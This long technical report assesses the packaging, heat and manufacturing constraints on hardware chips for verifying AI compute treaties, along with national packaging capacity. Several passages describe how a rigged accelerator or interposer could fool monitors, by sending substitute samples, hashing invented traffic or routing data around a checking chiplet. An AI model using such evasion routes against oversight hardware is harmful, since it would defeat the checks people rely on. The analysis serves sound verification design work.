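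Even the network-card row is optimistic, because a chip with 6.6-gigabit lanes cannot connect directly to a 106-gigabit lane. Another chip would have to receive the fast lane and split it into 17 slow ones, and that chip would need a package that can handle the fast lane.

By contrast, a power sensor like Texas Instruments' INA226 sends its readings over two wires at no more than about 3 megahertz. Its bond wires could be many times longer than usual without causing problems.

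### How much heat the package can remove

Petrie and Aarne would like a verification chip to recheck the work of one Blackwell computing unit, which means matching 1/192 of the accelerator. If the whole accelerator draws 1,200 watts, that share is 6.25 watts. A mature-node chip would draw more for the same work, but Petrie and Aarne don't say how much more. An exact ratio is hard to establish because the chips differ in design as well as manufacturing process.

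Judging by two older chips, matching the speed of one Blackwell unit would take roughly 10 to 30 watts. A Blackwell unit performs about 23 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which would take 10 watts at the efficiency of Google's 28-nanometre TPU. But 16-bit arithmetic uses more energy, and the TPU could do little besides multiply matrices. NVIDIA's V100 of 2017, a 12-nanometre chip, performed 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts. At that efficiency, a Blackwell unit's 12 trillion 16-bit operations a second would take nearly 30 watts. A 28-nanometre processor might need more, although a design with fewer functions than a V100 would save some power.

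Packaging engineers describe heat removal by thermal resistance, the number of degrees the chip warms above the surrounding air for each watt it uses:

chip temperature = air temperature + power × thermal resistance

Amkor's *CABGA* data sheet lists a temperature rise of about 37 degrees Celsius per watt for an 8-millimetre package and 17 for a 19-millimetre one, both without airflow. Even larger packages help little, with the company's MCM-PBGA range at 19 for a 27-millimetre package and 16 for a 35-millimetre one. In air at 40 degrees, a 6.25-watt chip in the best of these would reach 140 degrees. Makers of commercial chips usually set the maximum temperature between 85 and 125 degrees, so a chip in a plain wire-bond package in still air would overheat even at Blackwell's efficiency. A power sensor that draws a few thousandths of a watt would warm by less than a degree.

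Servers have fans or liquid cooling, and an assembler can improve the package. Intel's packaging handbook, *Ball Grid Array (BGA) Packaging* (2000), says that a heat sink can be attached to the top of a moulded package with thermal grease or glue, and ASE sells a version with copper set into the moulding. But the epoxy covers the face of the die, where the wires are, and conducts heat poorly. A layer 0.4 millimetres thick over a die 10 millimetres square has a thermal resistance of about 4.4 degrees per watt, assuming a typical epoxy and ignoring the heat that leaves through the circuit board. The layer therefore adds 28 degrees at 6.25 watts, which a heat sink can handle, but more than 130 degrees at 30 watts.

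A flip chip avoids this because its back faces up. Amkor (2018) describes attaching a copper lid directly to the die, which spreads the heat sideways and passes it to the server's cooling.

Some wire-bond packages can handle a hot chip. Intel's 1995 Pentium Pro processor used bond wires and dissipated more than 30 watts. Its die was mounted upside down against a metal plate in a large ceramic package, so the wires were on one side and the heat left from the other. But ceramic packages of this kind are much more expensive than moulded plastic ones, and a country that can assemble plastic packages can't necessarily make the ceramic ones.

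A hot chip also needs more wires because it draws more current. NAVSEA gives a typical limit of 0.25 amps for one bond wire. At 0.9 volts, a 6.25-watt chip draws about 7 amps, which takes 28 supply wires and another 28 for the return. A 30-watt chip needs around 270 wires in total, which would take up a large part of the 650 pads in the earlier example. Those wires bring power in at the edge of the die, while solder bumps can deliver it directly to the middle.

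Encrypting and receiving data produce heat too, in addition to rechecking computations. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of the accelerator's computing power and energy, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11 percent. For a 700-watt H100, that is about 20 watts and 77 watts, though dedicated encryption circuits could use less. A paper in the research archive of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, describes a very energy-efficient 28-nanometre link for chips that share a package, which uses 0.94 picojoules per bit. Even at that rate, receiving 3 terabytes a second would use about 23 watts.

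The package is the first obstacle to fast links, but for rechecking AI work the older process is. A wire-bond package with a heat sink could handle 6 watts, and probably 10, but a chip made on the older process may need 30 or more. The simplest solution is to recheck less. A processor a tenth as fast would use roughly 1 to 3 watts, which the 19-millimetre Amkor package could handle without a heat sink, at no more than about 90 degrees in 40-degree air.

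### Pairing a fast chip with a slow one

The two-chip network card, on which a slow trusted chip samples the traffic of a fast one, is a possible way round these limits. Suppose the fast flip-chip processor handles 800 gigabits a second and passes 1 gigabit a second to a trusted wire-bond chip. The trusted chip then sees one block of data in every 800. If it picks blocks at random, and can recognise a forbidden block when it sees one, the chance that k forbidden blocks all escape is:

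(1 − 1/800)^k

The chance that sampling misses every forbidden block is 37 percent if there are 800 of them and 1 percent if there are 3,700. At 64 kilobytes each, 3,700 blocks amount to about 240 megabytes, which the link carries in 2.4 milliseconds. Sampling would therefore expose a large hidden training run almost at once. It is much weaker against theft, because a stolen encryption key fits in one block, which sampling would miss 799 times out of 800.

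All of this assumes that the fast chip sends genuine samples. A rigged fast chip could wait for the trusted chip to request a block and then send a harmless substitute. To prevent this, the fast chip would have to send a hash of every block before the trusted chip chose which to request. A substitute would then not match the hash already sent. With 32-byte hashes, this takes about 0.4 gigabits a second, which a second slow connection could carry. The fast chip would also have to store the blocks until the trusted chip had chosen, which would take 100 megabytes of memory for each millisecond of delay.

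But the fast chip could also hash an invented stream from the start while sending different data down the cable. The trusted chip would then receive consistent evidence of traffic that was never sent. Detecting this requires comparing that evidence with the far end of the link, or with a second device that has its own copy of the signal.

Petrie and Aarne propose a related scheme for checking traffic between two guarantee processors that are too slow to authenticate everything. The processors share a secret key and a random seed. Every block carries a signature, but only the blocks selected by the seed have genuine ones, and the receiver checks a random fraction of those. An attacker who tampers with the cable cannot tell which blocks are safe to alter. The encryption hardware must run constantly, because its activity would otherwise reveal the selected blocks. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge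 that the data is no longer confidential and that the uncertainty makes the system's security much harder to reason about.

The scheme protects against an attacker between the two devices. It works less well if the fast chip is untrusted, because that chip sends only one block in 800 for signing and can leave that block unchanged while altering the others. The trusted chip can protect the key and choose the samples, but the verifier still has to confirm that the fast chip hashes the same data it transmits and that no traffic leaves by another route.

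A slower variant reads the accelerator's memory instead of network traffic. The Artix-7 can use four PCIe lanes at an older, slower setting, for about 2 gigabytes a second. At that rate, copying an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would take about 40 seconds. The contents change constantly during training, so the operator would have to pause the work or accept a copy that mixes data from different moments. The accelerator and the components between it and the card replace the fast chip, and the verifier has to trust them to return the true contents.

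In Cankaya's approach, each side uses its own chip and the two sides compare outputs, so neither has to trust the other's hardware. A mismatch would show that one of the chips was wrong, but not which one. However, to hash the full traffic, each side would need a fast chip that it trusted, and domestically made wire-bond packages would not handle these speeds.

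## When does a chip beside an accelerator need advanced packaging, and who can supply it?

A verification chip can be a finished part beside the accelerator (on the same circuit board, in the same tray or on a cable) or a bare die inside the accelerator's package. A server factory solders or plugs in the finished part like any other component. The accelerator's packager has to add the bare die while assembling the accelerator. The objection that verification chips need advanced packaging is correct for most chips inside the package, but not for most separate modules.

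### Why memory traffic needs an interposer

The main thing a monitor can see from inside the package is memory traffic. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, describe NVIDIA's H100 accelerator as a processor die and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or five in some versions, on top of an interposer. Each stack has 1,024 data connections. If five stacks share the H100's 3 terabytes a second, each connection carries:

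3,000 GB/s × 8 / (5 × 1,024) ≈ 4.7 Gb/s

That is slower than the 6.6 gigabits a second that Xilinx's wire-bonded FPGAs can manage on one lane. The difficulty is the number of connections. Five stacks have 5,120, and an interlock between the memory and the processor would need twice as many (10,240). A wire-bond die 10 millimetres square has about 650 pads. Ordinary flip-chip bumps, spaced 150 micrometres apart, would need 230 square millimetres of silicon for the data connections alone. Microbumps spaced 45 micrometres apart, which is typical for accelerators, would need only 21 square millimetres.

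The wiring underneath has to be equally fine. Copper tracks on an ordinary package substrate are around 10 micrometres wide, too wide to bring thousands of signals out from under one edge of a die. A chip factory can print lines about a micrometre wide or less on silicon, so the packager places a slab of silicon carrying these finer lines between the dies and the substrate.

TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate, and most leading accelerators depend on it. A chip factory first etches deep holes into a silicon wafer, fills them with copper and prints wiring on top. The packager attaches the processor dies and memory stacks to this wafer with microbumps and fills the gaps with resin. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the copper is exposed, adds larger solder bumps there, cuts the wafer into pieces and solders each piece to a substrate.

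Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) replaces the full slab with small silicon bridges inside the substrate, under the places where two dies meet. This uses less silicon, but the dies still need fine bumps above each bridge, and the substrate maker has to embed the bridges accurately.

A packager can't remove a faulty die once the resin has set, so one bad chiplet ruins the processor and all the memory around it. Packagers therefore want known good dies, which a tester has checked before assembly by touching their contacts with fine needles. If each die works with probability p and assembly causes no faults, a package of n dies works with probability pⁿ. At p = 99 percent, 93.2 percent of seven-die packages would work, compared with 92.3 percent of eight-die packages. A manufacturer that added a verification chiplet of that quality would lose about 1 percent of its finished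 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate 1 to 2 percent of extra cost in typical circumstances, or 5 percent if a regulation required it. The verification chiplet would therefore need much stricter testing than its own price would justify.

### Why the accelerator's packager has to cooperate

Chiplets from different companies need a common electrical interface. Intel, AMD, TSMC, Samsung and others published one, Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), in 2022. Its version for advanced packages has 64 data lanes in each direction per block, and its version for ordinary flip-chip substrates has 16. At 32 gigabits a second per lane, each block carries 256 gigabytes a second each way in the advanced version and 64 in the ordinary one.

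The slower figure matches the bandwidth of the H100's PCIe connection, which is 128 gigabytes a second in both directions combined. A chiplet that only checked PCIe traffic could therefore sit on the substrate next to the interposer, attached with ordinary flip-chip bumps. A monitor inside the package doesn't always need advanced packaging. But the accelerator's designer would still have to add a matching interface to the processor die and leave space for the chiplet, and the accelerator's packager would have to mount it.

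The changes are more extensive when the package uses an interposer. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains that each CoWoS interposer suits one processor design. Its layout depends on the number, size and position of the dies, and it must also meet that processor's power and heat requirements. Large interposers exceed the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so the factory has to stitch several exposures together. Adding a die therefore requires a new interposer and another round of testing, which nobody outside the accelerator's supply chain can do alone.

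### Better data, in the wrong hands

In exchange, the verifier gets a monitor that reads a model's weights and intermediate results as they move, without relying on the accelerator to report them. Petrie and Aarne also expect tampering to be harder. A retrofitted device is easier to disconnect from the accelerator than a built-in one, whereas altering logic on a chip with its own protective enclosure would probably require something like a focused ion beam, a laboratory machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale.

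All this means that the verifying state gives up assembling its monitor at home. TSMC packages NVIDIA's accelerators, and Chinese companies package Huawei's. A Chinese company would therefore install the monitor that the United States used to verify China's Huawei accelerators, and a Taiwanese company working to an American company's design would install the one that China used to verify American data centres. Cankaya's draft assumes that each government colludes with all its domestic companies. Under that assumption, the prover's side controls the most sensitive step in both cases. A state could still cut and test its own chiplets at home, but it would then have to hand them over as bare dies.

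Secret keys offer partial protection. The verifier could put a key into each chiplet before handing it over, then check after assembly that a chiplet with that key responds. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) goes further and doesn't assume that the assembler is trusted. It spreads the check across several chiplets in the package using multi-party computation, which lets participants compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. The check therefore doesn't depend on a single security chip, and the chiplets' raw identifying signatures stay hidden. The scheme is meant to counter cloning, overproduction and substitution, which the paper treats as serious risks when a package combines parts from many vendors.

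A genuine chiplet can be useless if data bypasses it. The company that designs the interposer decides where the wires go, so it could add a second route between processor and memory, hidden under the dies. The 2023 survey *Designing Secure Interconnects for Modern Microelectronics* lists assembly houses among the parties to a chiplet system that may be untrustworthy. It recommends that chiplets authenticate each other over links such as UCIe, but this authentication wouldn't reveal an undeclared link.

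*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of designs that put all security into one chiplet. Such a chiplet can monitor only what the network inside the package delivers to it, so a malicious neighbouring chiplet can try to act where it cannot observe. The network may contain a hardware Trojan, and so may the security chiplet if an untrusted factory made it.

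### Making the interposer the monitor

One approach is to put the checks into the interposer. The idea goes back to *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020). ("2.5D" means placing dies side by side on an interposer.) A normal interposer contains only wires. The paper uses an active interposer, which also has transistors, to carry the entire network between the chiplets. The builder buys powerful chiplets on the open market and assumes that they contain Trojans or run malicious code. The chiplets can only reach each other through the interposer, so they cannot avoid its checks.

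Each chiplet connects to a port in the interposer that attaches a fixed identity to every request, so one chiplet cannot impersonate another. A transaction monitor in front of each memory checks requests against a list of rules. An address rule states whether a particular processor core may read a range of memory, write to it, or both. A data rule stops a core from writing a particular value, such as a secret key, to places where others could read it. The monitor blocks any request that no rule allows, and it gives the same refusal whether the memory is protected or unused, so an attacker learns little from it.

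The team designed a system of 64 small Arm processor cores on four chiplets, with four memory chiplets around them, and tested it in simulation. In one test, the cores shared a calculation and one tried to overwrite another's result. In a second, a core tried to write out a secret key. The interposer blocked both attempts. The security features increased the longest signal delay by about 1 percent and power use by 13 percent. Supporting twice as many rules roughly doubled most of the overhead.

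*Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) extended the design to chiplets that keep local copies of shared data. These chiplets exchange messages to keep the copies consistent, and a rigged chiplet can use valid-looking messages to overwrite memory it isn't allowed to change. The extension adds checkers where messages enter the interposer. Williams and colleagues report that the checkers slowed standard test programs by about 4 percent on average in a 64-core system.

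Active interposers are attractive for a treaty because they don't need a modern factory. Williams and colleagues expect designers to use 65- or 90-nanometre processes, and think it realistic for a trusted domestic plant to make them. The circuits in their example fill under 3 percent of the interposer, which limits how many interposers are lost to manufacturing defects. A verification chip of this kind would be easy to make on a mature process, but a wire-bond plant couldn't package it. The microbumps in the simulated system are 10 micrometres apart, closer together than those on today's accelerators, and a wire-bond plant has no equipment for attaching dies to them.

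The design is also much slower and smaller than an AI accelerator. Its longest delay, 9.83 nanoseconds, implies a clock of about 100 megahertz, and one 32-bit bus at that rate moves 0.4 gigabytes a second. The H100's memory traffic is more than 7,000 times greater. The simulated interposer covers 6.2 square millimetres, compared with 814 for the H100's processor die alone. Support for UCIe is left for future work. The rules control which core may access which memory, but they don't detect whether the cores are training a forbidden model, so the interposer would need to hash or sample traffic as well.

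Nabeel and colleagues assume that one trusted builder designs the interposer, has it made and assembles the system in a trusted plant. That suits a defence agency buying chips on the open market, but a treaty has two builders who distrust each other, and engineering won't remove that obstacle. If the verifier makes the interposer, all of the prover's model weights pass through the verifier's silicon. If the prover makes it, the verifier has no more reason to trust it than to trust the accelerator on top. A shared design made under joint supervision might satisfy both, but then neither state would be assembling the system alone.

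### Who has advanced packaging in 2026

**Taiwan** has by far the largest share of accelerator packaging, and it is adding more. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) reports that the head of Taiwan's science council announced the three plants in July. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* quotes TSMC's chief executive as counting 13 plants in progress in Taiwan for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging, and five or six plants abroad.

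**South Korea** is strong in memory, for which Taiwan depends on others. The trade publication 3D InCites reported in January 2025 that Samsung and SK Hynix package most of their memory, including high-bandwidth memory, in South Korea, and that Samsung also does 3D packaging for companies whose processors it makes. South Korea is therefore probably closer than any other country to supplying everything above the substrate by itself.

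**The United States** had about 3 percent of the world's packaging when its government was preparing the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and very little of that was advanced. Intel now stacks dies in the country, mainly in New Mexico, using a method called Foveros, but it does some of its EMIB packaging in Malaysia. The country lacks CoWoS, the packaging process used for NVIDIA's accelerators.

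Several companies plan to fill the gap in Arizona. In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy advanced packaging and testing from Amkor there. The agreement builds on a 2024 memorandum that specifically included CoWoS, according to The Tribune's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in US*. Amkor's plant in Peoria should start production in early 2028, and GPEC, the region's economic development council, expects a second phase to be complete by the end of 2029. TSMC wants its own CoWoS lines in Arizona before 2029. Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion* puts TSMC's total pledge at $265 billion for 12 chip and packaging facilities.

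Under a five-year, $2 billion agreement, GlobalFoundries will make the interposers for TSMC at its factory in Malta, New York, with volume production starting in the first half of 2028. GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018, but interposers don't need them. The companies haven't said whether these interposers will go to Arizona, or how TSMC and Amkor will divide the assembly. The interposers are for the version of CoWoS with a full silicon slab, whereas NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators use a newer version with silicon bridges. High-bandwidth memory will have to come from Asia for some time, although Micron and SK Hynix intend to open American assembly plants this decade. Tom's Hardware expects a complete domestic supply chain by 2029 or 2030.

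**China** has large packaging companies, but its advanced production is more limited. JCET, its biggest contract assembler, announced in 2023 that it was making chiplet packages in volume. SJ Semiconductor, in Jiangyin, offers packages with interposers and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2020. The best-documented case is Tongfu Microelectronics. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) describes how AMD sold 85 percent of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou and Penang, Malaysia, to Tongfu's affiliates in 2016 for about $371 million. A Chinese state fund supplied roughly three quarters of the money. The plants also received a permanent, irrevocable licence to AMD's packaging technology, which they may use for any customer.

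Huawei's chip-design subsidiary is one of Tongfu's important customers, but none of the public filings Wilcox reviewed shows Tongfu using AMD's technology for anyone but AMD. The licence transferred processes for mounting dies on substrates, which are a foundation for advanced packaging but not all of it. TSMC, not Tongfu, packages AMD's MI300X accelerator.

#### What the export controls restrict

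Since April 2025, American rules have required a company to have a licence to ship advanced computing chips, such as accelerators, through a packager that the US government hasn't approved. No Chinese packager is on the approved list. Tongfu's Malaysian plant can't join it either, because eligibility depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The rule presumes that logic chips at 16 nanometres and below are advanced, so it wouldn't restrict a 28-nanometre verification chip in its own package. But a Chinese company would need an American licence to do the final assembly of an American accelerator with a verification chiplet inside.

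Sources disagree about how badly the controls hurt Chinese packaging. Asia Times argues that China's market share and technology make its packaging industry relatively immune to American restrictions, unlike its chip factories. But Wilcox cites a Chinese securities report from March 2026 that identifies packaging capacity, not chip fabrication, as the limit on deploying AI chips. Both could be true, since a company may be free to buy equipment and still have too few production lines.

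Memory is the harder limit. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and an interposer is of little use to an AI accelerator without memory stacks. Huawei said in 2025 that it would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design, but it is unclear how much of it Chinese factories can produce. Large substrates are a bottleneck for everyone, because nearly all of them use an insulating film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto.

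### Flip chip as the middle case

Most fast verification modules would need flip-chip packaging, but nothing more advanced. Nobody seems to publish a count of countries with flip-chip lines, but the locations of known plants give a minimum. The table covers lines that can handle processors or similarly complex chips.

| Place | Companies with flip-chip lines | Interposers, bridges or 3D stacks in volume |
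|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | ASE, TSMC | Yes |
| South Korea | Amkor, Samsung | Yes |
| China | Tongfu, JCET, Intel | Yes, with limited memory |
| United States | Intel | Yes at Intel; CoWoS planned for 2028–29 |
| Malaysia | Intel, Tongfu | Yes, at Intel |
| Japan | Amkor | Mostly development lines |
| Singapore | UTAC, JCET | Little |
| Vietnam | Intel | None known |
| Canada | IBM | Small volumes |

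At least nine places have flip-chip packaging, while about five have advanced packaging in volume. The United States and China both have flip chip already, so each could package a network tap or a replacement network chip at home without waiting for packaging plants in Arizona or for Chinese-made memory.

The list overstates other countries' ability to package chips independently. Intel owns Vietnam's main processor-packaging plant, and American and Chinese companies own most of Malaysia's. A Malaysian government that distrusted both the United States and China could not treat a chip from Intel's or Tongfu's lines as home-made, even if every worker on the line were Malaysian. It would need a plant it controlled. By that stricter test, the countries with their own flip-chip packaging are mainly Taiwan, South Korea, China, the United States and Japan. Singapore also qualifies through UTAC if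 the company's foreign investors don't rule it out.

A new flip-chip line is a smaller project than an interposer plant, but it needs a bumping line, which a wire-bond shop doesn't have. A government could send its wafers abroad for bumping and do the final assembly at home, but a foreign company would then handle the bare silicon.

### Could a treaty rely on separate modules alone?

Supporters of home assembly can reply that a treaty never needs to put anything inside the accelerator's package, and that machines already in data centres can only take separate modules. Inspectors would only have to notice if someone removed a module. Petrie and Aarne observe that a state under verification will try to cheat secretly, because a state willing to break the treaty openly would have no reason to fool the monitors.

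Modules cannot monitor anything that stays inside the machine, such as the traffic among the accelerators in an NVL72 rack. How much this matters depends on how much work one rack can do without the outside network.

Training the largest models takes far more than one rack. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 16,000 H100s for at least 54 days, or 864,000 H100-days. If a Blackwell accelerator does the work of 2.5 H100s, one rack does the work of 180 and would need more than 13 years for the same run. A state hiding such a run would have to connect many racks, and the traffic between them would pass the taps. Training methods that exchange data less often would reduce this traffic but couldn't eliminate it.

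More efficient training weakens the point. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. One NVL72 could do the same computing in about 21 months, and faster chips and better methods might cut that to weeks within a few years. Smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning an existing model, already fit inside one rack.

So modules may be enough for a treaty that limits only the largest training runs. They are weaker if the treaty also limits fine-tuning or how states use their models. When people use a model over a network, the requests and answers still cross the monitored links, and the verifier can have a sample of them re-run. But if a job starts and finishes inside the rack, the verifier would mainly see its power use. Memory readings through a plug-in card could help, if the verifier accepts the risk that the accelerator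 falsifies them.

Modules are also much cheaper to inspect. If a dishonest packager has altered 1 percent of a large batch of chips, inspectors must take apart about 300 at random to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 5 percent. If the chips are chiplets inside accelerators that cost around $30,000 each, inspectors would destroy about $9 million of hardware per batch, and the owner would be giving them its most advanced silicon to study. Three hundred network chips would cost a small fraction of that, and 300 power sensors would cost almost nothing.

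States could also combine the two positions by starting with modules on existing machines and adding chiplets or trusted interposers to later generations, if the accelerator makers and their packagers agreed. In the first stage, the United States and China could each package their own devices, including fast ones. A state with only wire-bond plants could make its own sensors, security processors and the slow, trusted half of a two-chip design, but it would have to get the fast chips from someone else.

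## Which countries can assemble wire-bond chips at home?

Many places have the skill to bond wires. *Automatic Wire Bonders*, an equipment list from the University of Waterloo in Canada, includes a machine that attaches up to 17 wires a second. At ten a second, it could wire 10,000 chips with 40 wires each in about 11 hours. But a treaty would need a production line that can also saw, mould and test the chips, and run for months with few faults. And if a country has good lines, other customers' orders may already fill them.

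### Where the assembly lines are

SEMI, a chip industry trade association, keeps a database of plants that assemble and test chips. SEMI (2024) counted 670. Contract assemblers ran about 500, and chipmakers ran the other 170 for their own products. More than 100 plants offered QFN (quad flat no-leads), the leadframe type that Infineon uses for its security chip. More plants than that must be able to bond wires, because other leadframe packages and many substrate packages also contain bond wires. SEMI (2026) lists more than 820 plants, with the largest additions in China and Taiwan, though some of the additions may be old plants that earlier editions missed.

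The 2024 edition lists more than 150 contract assembly plants in China, more than 130 in Taiwan and more than 60 in Southeast Asia. That leaves at most about 160 for Japan, South Korea, Europe and the Americas together. Chipmakers have more than 50 lines of their own in Southeast Asia, about 45 in China, nearly 20 in the Americas and more than 12 in Europe.

Counting plants gives a small specialist as much weight as a giant factory. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by the consultancy BCG and the American chip industry's association, SIA, estimates capacity instead. The table compares each region's share of assembly and testing capacity with its share of capacity for making logic chips at 28 nanometres and older, the kind of manufacturing a simple verification chip would need. The figures are for 2022 and don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

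| Region | Share of assembly and test capacity | Share of logic wafer capacity, 28 nm and older |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 30% | 33% |
| Taiwan | 27% | 30% |
| South Korea | 9% | 5% |
| Japan | 6% | 10% |
| Europe (EU only for assembly) | 4% | 4% |
| United States | 3% | 8% |
| All others | 20% | 9% |

For assembly, "all others" covers Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Singapore, Mexico, Vietnam, Indonesia, Canada, Brazil, Costa Rica, India, Israel and Morocco. Including the five named in the table, at least 18 countries and territories outside the EU had some assembly capacity. This supports the claim that "many" countries can package chips, with two reservations.

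The shares in the table combine all kinds of packaging. BCG and SIA value the whole packaging market at $95 billion and conventional packaging, which includes most wire bonding, at $51 billion. A country's share of wire bonding alone could be noticeably higher or lower than its share in the table.

National shares of capacity are based on where a plant is, not who owns it. Amkor has its headquarters in the United States, but 3D InCites lists its plants in Taiwan, China, South Korea, Japan, Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines. BCG and SIA forecast that Vietnam's share of world capacity will grow from under 1 percent to about 9 percent by 2032, but much of that growth will come from foreign companies such as Amkor and Intel. Foreign ownership limits a government's choices less for wire bonding than for flip chip. For example, Carsem, a large wire-bond assembler, belongs to a Malaysian group.

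### How many machines ten million chips would need

Ten million chips, at one per accelerator, would cover a world stock within Harack and colleagues' range. The time needed to wire them is:

machine-days = (chips × wires per chip) / (wires per second × 86,400 × share of time working)

At 40 wires per chip, the job requires 400 million wires. Bonding ten wires a second without a pause would take 40 million seconds. Dividing by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day, gives about 463 machine-days.

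Ten wires a second is a cautious estimate for the ball bonders that most packaging plants use. Thomasnet's *IC Ball Bonder offers 35 µm fine pitch capability* (2004) describes a machine that already took only 63 milliseconds per wire, or about 16 wires a second. C2MI, a Canadian packaging laboratory, gives 65 milliseconds for its own bonder. Wedge bonders are slower, and ASMPT's *AB550* data sheet lists nine wires a second for one of them. Manufacturers quote their best speeds, so the average over a production run would be lower.

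Bonders also have to stop while operators change wire spools and worn tips, clear jams and load new leadframes. Assuming a bonder works 70 percent of the time, the job takes about 661 machine-days. The next table applies the same speed and working time to three kinds of chip.

| Ten million chips of this kind | Wires per chip | Machine-days | Bonders to finish in a month | Bonders to finish in a year |
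|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensor | 10 | 165 | 6 | 1 |
| Security processor | 40 | 661 | about 22 | 2 |
| Server management processor | 300 | 4,960 | about 165 | 14 |

These are small numbers for the industry. Evertiq's *Kulicke & Soffa receives major order for advanced ball bonding* reports that one assembly company ordered 1,000 bonders, for delivery from 2024. Running 70 percent of the time, those machines could wire all ten million security processors in about 16 hours. Two bonders could wire enough of these chips to supply one for each accelerator, for every ten million accelerators shipped per year.

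The calculation leaves out every step except bonding, including sawing, moulding and testing. Testing could easily take longer than bonding. If each chip spends ten seconds in a test socket while the maker checks it and loads its keys, ten million chips would occupy one socket for about 1,157 days, although most testers handle several chips at once.

Before production starts, engineers have to qualify the package, which means showing that it will survive years of use. They put samples through heat, damp and repeated temperature changes. A common test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the samples fail, the engineers have to find the cause and start again. A new plant would probably spend far more time qualifying the package than bonding the chips in the order.

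### The United States: many small lines

The American share of 3 percent reflects cost more than ability. According to 3D InCites, companies started moving assembly overseas almost as soon as the chip industry began, because it was cheaper. Conventional packaging needs a lot of labour and earns thin margins, so BCG and SIA recommend that the United States expand it mainly in nearby countries with lower costs.

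BCG and SIA list five American assembly sites that companies announced between 2020 and 2023. Four of them, from Amkor, Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix, are for advanced packaging rather than wire bonding. The fifth is from Rochester Electronics in Newburyport, Massachusetts, which specialises in chips that their original makers have discontinued. It handles small batches of many different parts, often in old package types, so its work is closer to what a verification programme would need than the work of a plant for AI accelerators.

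The United States also has a network of assemblers for military chips. The Department of Defense and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry programme in 2003, and the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits its suppliers. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists packaging and assembly among the accredited services. Suppliers must document each chip's chain of custody and prevent tampering. Military rules require programmes to use accredited suppliers for many chips custom-designed for military use.

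NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023) counts 83 accredited suppliers with 193 services in nine areas, but doesn't give a separate total for packaging. In October 2017, 30 of the accredited sites did packaging and assembly, all but one of them in the United States. They included contract assemblers, defence companies and three government sites: DMEA's in California, the National Security Agency's in Maryland and the nuclear weapons programme's in Kansas City. The US government can therefore have a chip packaged on its own premises. The accredited suppliers also include chip factories, among them GlobalFoundries plants in Vermont and New York, so accredited suppliers could handle every stage of making a verification chip.

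These plants are not built to package millions of chips. DMEA says the government typically needs low volumes, and government purchases make up about 2 percent of semiconductor demand, according to the NDIA presentation. Frontgrade's *DLA-Certified Manufacturing & Screening Services* describes an accredited plant in Colorado Springs with a 5,100-square-foot cleanroom, a little larger than a basketball court. Twenty-two bonders would fit in a room that size, but probably not with the other equipment the job requires. Military and space chips also often go into sealed ceramic packages, so an accredited assembler may have plenty of experience with wire bonding but little with moulding plastic packages by the million.

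The United States could close the gap by paying an accredited assembler to install more bonders, moulding presses and testers, or by accrediting a commercial line. Many accredited suppliers already run trusted and ordinary production side by side, and customers have to ask for the trusted version. Neither option looks like a major industrial project because few machines are needed, though recruiting and clearing staff could take time.

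### China: volume to spare

China has enough wire-bond capacity that ten million chips would be a minor order. LaPedus, in *ASE, Amkor Top OSAT Rankings But China Gains Ground*, gives figures from the research firm TrendForce for the ten largest contract assemblers in 2024. Four are Chinese:

| Company | Share of the top ten's revenue | Approximate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| JCET | 12.0% | $5.0 billion |
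| Tongfu Microelectronics | 8.0% | $3.3 billion |
| HT-Tech | 4.8% | $2.0 billion |
| WiseRoad | 3.7% | $1.5 billion |

The Chinese companies in the top ten together earned about $11.8 billion, more than a quarter of the group's $41.56 billion in revenue. Taiwan's ASE alone earned $18.54 billion. The Chinese figures include plants abroad, such as Tongfu's in Malaysia, so they overstate what the companies do at home. WiseRoad's assembly business is largely UTAC, a Singaporean company that LaPedus says WiseRoad was considering selling. Until WiseRoad sells it, Singapore cannot count UTAC as free of Chinese control.

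HT-Tech is probably the best suited to packaging a verification chip. TrendForce describes it as mass-producing low- and mid-range packages, largely for Chinese customers, and its revenue grew by 26 percent in 2024. JCET also sells standard packaging, and rising demand quickly filled its standard lines that year. Full lines would not much hinder a government that wanted 22 bonders for a month, because it could ask a domestic company to delay other customers' orders.

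China also has a third of the world's capacity for making logic chips at 28 nanometres and older, and BCG and SIA expect so much new capacity that supply will substantially exceed demand. China could therefore make and package a verification chip domestically.

### Starting a line in India and restoring one in Russia

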